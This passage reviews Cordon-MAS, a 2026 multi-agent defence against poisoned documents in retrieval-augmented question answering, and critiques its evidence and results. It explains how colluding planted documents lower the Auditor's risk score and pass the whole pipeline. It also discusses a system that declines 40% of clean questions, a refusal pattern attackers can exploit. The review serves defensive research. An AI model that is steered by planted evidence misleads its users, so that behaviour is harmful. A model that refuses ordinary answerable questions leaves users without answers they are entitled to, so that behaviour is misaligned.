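Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, isolate the part of the system that writes the answer instead. It has four components, each a language model with its own instructions:

1. The Extractor reads the documents and turns each relevant statement into a short record with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "coltsfoot – supports – sleep".
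2. The Auditor compares records from different documents and rejects suspicious ones. It never sees the documents.
3. The Gate decides whether the remaining records are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, the system declines to answer.
4. The Synthesizer writes the answer from the approved records alone.

The Auditor's risk score combines two numbers between 0 and 1. S is the share of records about the same subject, from other documents, that agree with the record. I is its influence, measured by how much the answer changes without it:

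R = I · (1 − S)

The Auditor rejects a record if R is above 0.65 and approves it if R is at most 0.45. A planted statement that strongly affects the answer but has no support in other documents might have S = 0 and I = 0.8. Its risk R is then 0.8, so the Auditor rejects it. The Auditor would treat a true report found in only one document the same way.

Two planted documents that agree can lower the score R by lowering both of its factors, S and I. If half of the other records agree, S is 0.5, and R falls to 0.4 even if I stays at 0.8. The value of I will probably fall too, because leave-one-out tests understate the influence of duplicates.

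### Can a prompt force attention to zero?

Yu and colleagues argue that a simpler defence, telling the model to ignore suspicious passages, can't fully work. To judge whether a token is suspicious, the model has to compute attention scores for it. This mixes some of the token's content into the model's internal state, and later layers pass that content on. No prompt can therefore guarantee that the attention weights on the poisoned tokens add up to zero. If the Synthesizer never receives the documents, it has no poisoned tokens to attend to.

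They call this an informal observation, not a theorem, because a proof would have to rule out every possible prompt and every pattern of attention. The narrower claim that an ordinary softmax never gives a token exactly zero attention is easy to prove, though, because an exponential is never zero. Only rounding or a mask that blocks the token can make its attention weight exactly zero.

The claim has limited value because its proof applies to every visible token in every prompt, including the harmless ones. A token that scores 20 points below the evidence gets about two billionths of the evidence's weight. That weight is above zero, but the token has a negligible effect in a single attention calculation unless its value vector is enormous.

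Safety requires limiting a planted passage's influence, but the model can still pay some attention to it. Suppose a model has to choose between a right and a wrong answer, and the right one leads by 4 points before the final softmax. If a planted passage reduces the lead to 3 points, the probability of the wrong answer rises from 1.8% to 4.7%, but a model that always gives the more likely answer still gives the right one. In *ShieldRAG* (2026), for example, attackers rewrote their documents to pass the filter. Poisoned evidence then reached the second round of retrieval for 65% of questions, but the attackers got the answer they wanted on only 27%.

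Zero attention to the documents is also not enough for safety. Yu and colleagues tested their system without the Auditor, but still showed the Synthesizer only extracted records. The table compares attack success rates on five datasets, including SciFact (scientific claims) and FiQA (questions about finance).

| Dataset | No defence | Cordon-MAS | Cordon-MAS without the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
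| SciFact | 62% | 2% | 51% |
| FiQA | 18% | 4% | 57% |
| Natural Questions | 8% | 0% | 25% |
| MS MARCO | 21% | 5% | 27% |
| HotpotQA | 29% | 0% | 43% |
| Average | 27.5% | 2.1% | 41% |

Without the Auditor, the system did worse than no defence on four of the five datasets, although the Synthesizer's attention to the planted documents was zero. The last column comes from separate runs, in which the full system's rate averaged 6%, but that difference is far too small to explain the result. Extraction may help the attacker, because it turns a dubious passage into a bare statement of fact, and the Synthesizer's instructions describe the records it receives as verified. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from checking the records, and cutting off attention achieves little by itself.

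The comparison with prompts doesn't isolate the effect of attention either. On SciFact and Natural Questions, telling the model to look for contradictions reduced the attack success rate from 34% to 24%. A two-step prompt, which first classified the documents as safe or dangerous, reduced it to 10%, and Cordon-MAS reduced it to 0%. But Cordon-MAS also audits statements and can refuse to answer, and the researchers didn't measure attention in any of these systems. The figures for the first prompt also need checking, because the model reportedly answered "I don't know" to 82% of the poisoned questions and endorsed the false claim on 24%. The scoring rules count "I don't know" as a rejection, so these shouldn't add up to more than 100%.

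### What passes the extraction step

The Extractor removes persuasive language and instructions but is told not to judge whether a statement is true, so a plain falsehood can become a record. On average, the system retrieved 151 planted documents per dataset and extracted 42 records from them, of which the Auditor approved about seven.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missing records may be extraction failures. A better Extractor might miss fewer genuine facts but also let more planted claims through to the Auditor. They therefore describe the 2.1% as a lower bound on the attack success rate.

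The Auditor's printed instructions include a space for "clean reference claims" alongside the claims to be audited. In real use, nobody would know in advance which claims are clean, and the paper states that the defence has no access to such labels. If the tests filled this space with records known to be clean, the results overstate how well the defence works.

The system did much worse on a larger sample from SciFact. The attack succeeded against the original Auditor on 46.9% of about 100 questions, compared with 2% of the earlier 50. Random variation in the questions can't plausibly explain so large a gap. Yu and colleagues say that the second sample contained more planted documents that agreed with one another. An improved Auditor, which also uses the model's own knowledge to judge whether a claim is plausible, reduced the rate to 26.5%, compared with 65.3% with no defence. They consider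 this the more reliable estimate for SciFact. On the larger sample from Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on 4 of 99 questions with the defence and 8 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

CorruptRAG, an attack that presents falsehoods as recent corrections, had similar success on SciFact. With five planted documents per question, it succeeded 62% of the time without a defence, 60% with the original Auditor and 26% with the improved one. However, the improved Auditor treats a claim as high-risk whenever the model rates it implausible, no matter how many documents support it. This is a drawback because people use retrieval largely to supply facts that the model lacks, and the model will rate some true facts implausible.

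In the strongest adaptive attack, several planted documents confirmed one another's claims. These claims passed the Auditor 70.3% of the time and the whole pipeline 63.3% of the time. Yu and colleagues also list attack success rates of 8% to 10% for this attack, which they estimated by scaling other results. They conclude that agreement between documents is no longer useful evidence once an attacker controls enough of them, and that the system would then need outside information, such as who published each document.

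### The price of isolation

Cordon-MAS takes 2.2 times as long as ordinary retrieval and costs 2.8 times as much. It also answered only 60% of clean questions, which is a larger drawback. The rate was lowest on HotpotQA, at 40%, because the Extractor processes each document separately and misses conclusions that depend on two of them.

The system skipped many questions, but it was right more often than the undefended model on those it answered. On SciFact, it answered 74% of the clean questions and got 86% of those right, which is 64% of all questions, compared with 46% for the undefended model. On Natural Questions, it answered half and got 78% of those right, which is 39% of all questions, compared with 66% for the undefended model.

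How often the defence refuses to answer clean questions depends heavily on its design. During development, changes to the components' instructions raised the share of clean SciFact questions answered from 14% to 74%. This is evidence against Yu and colleagues' argument that the defence reveals the problem but doesn't create it.

Refusing is often better than giving an answer chosen by an attacker. A hospital might prefer no answer about a drug to a false one, though a shop's help desk might not. But an attacker could also use refusals to stop Cordon-MAS from answering questions about a particular subject, without getting a false statement past its Auditor. The system declined 40% of clean questions, and its Gate blocked an average of 67% of poisoned ones. On SciFact, the figures were 26% and 86%.
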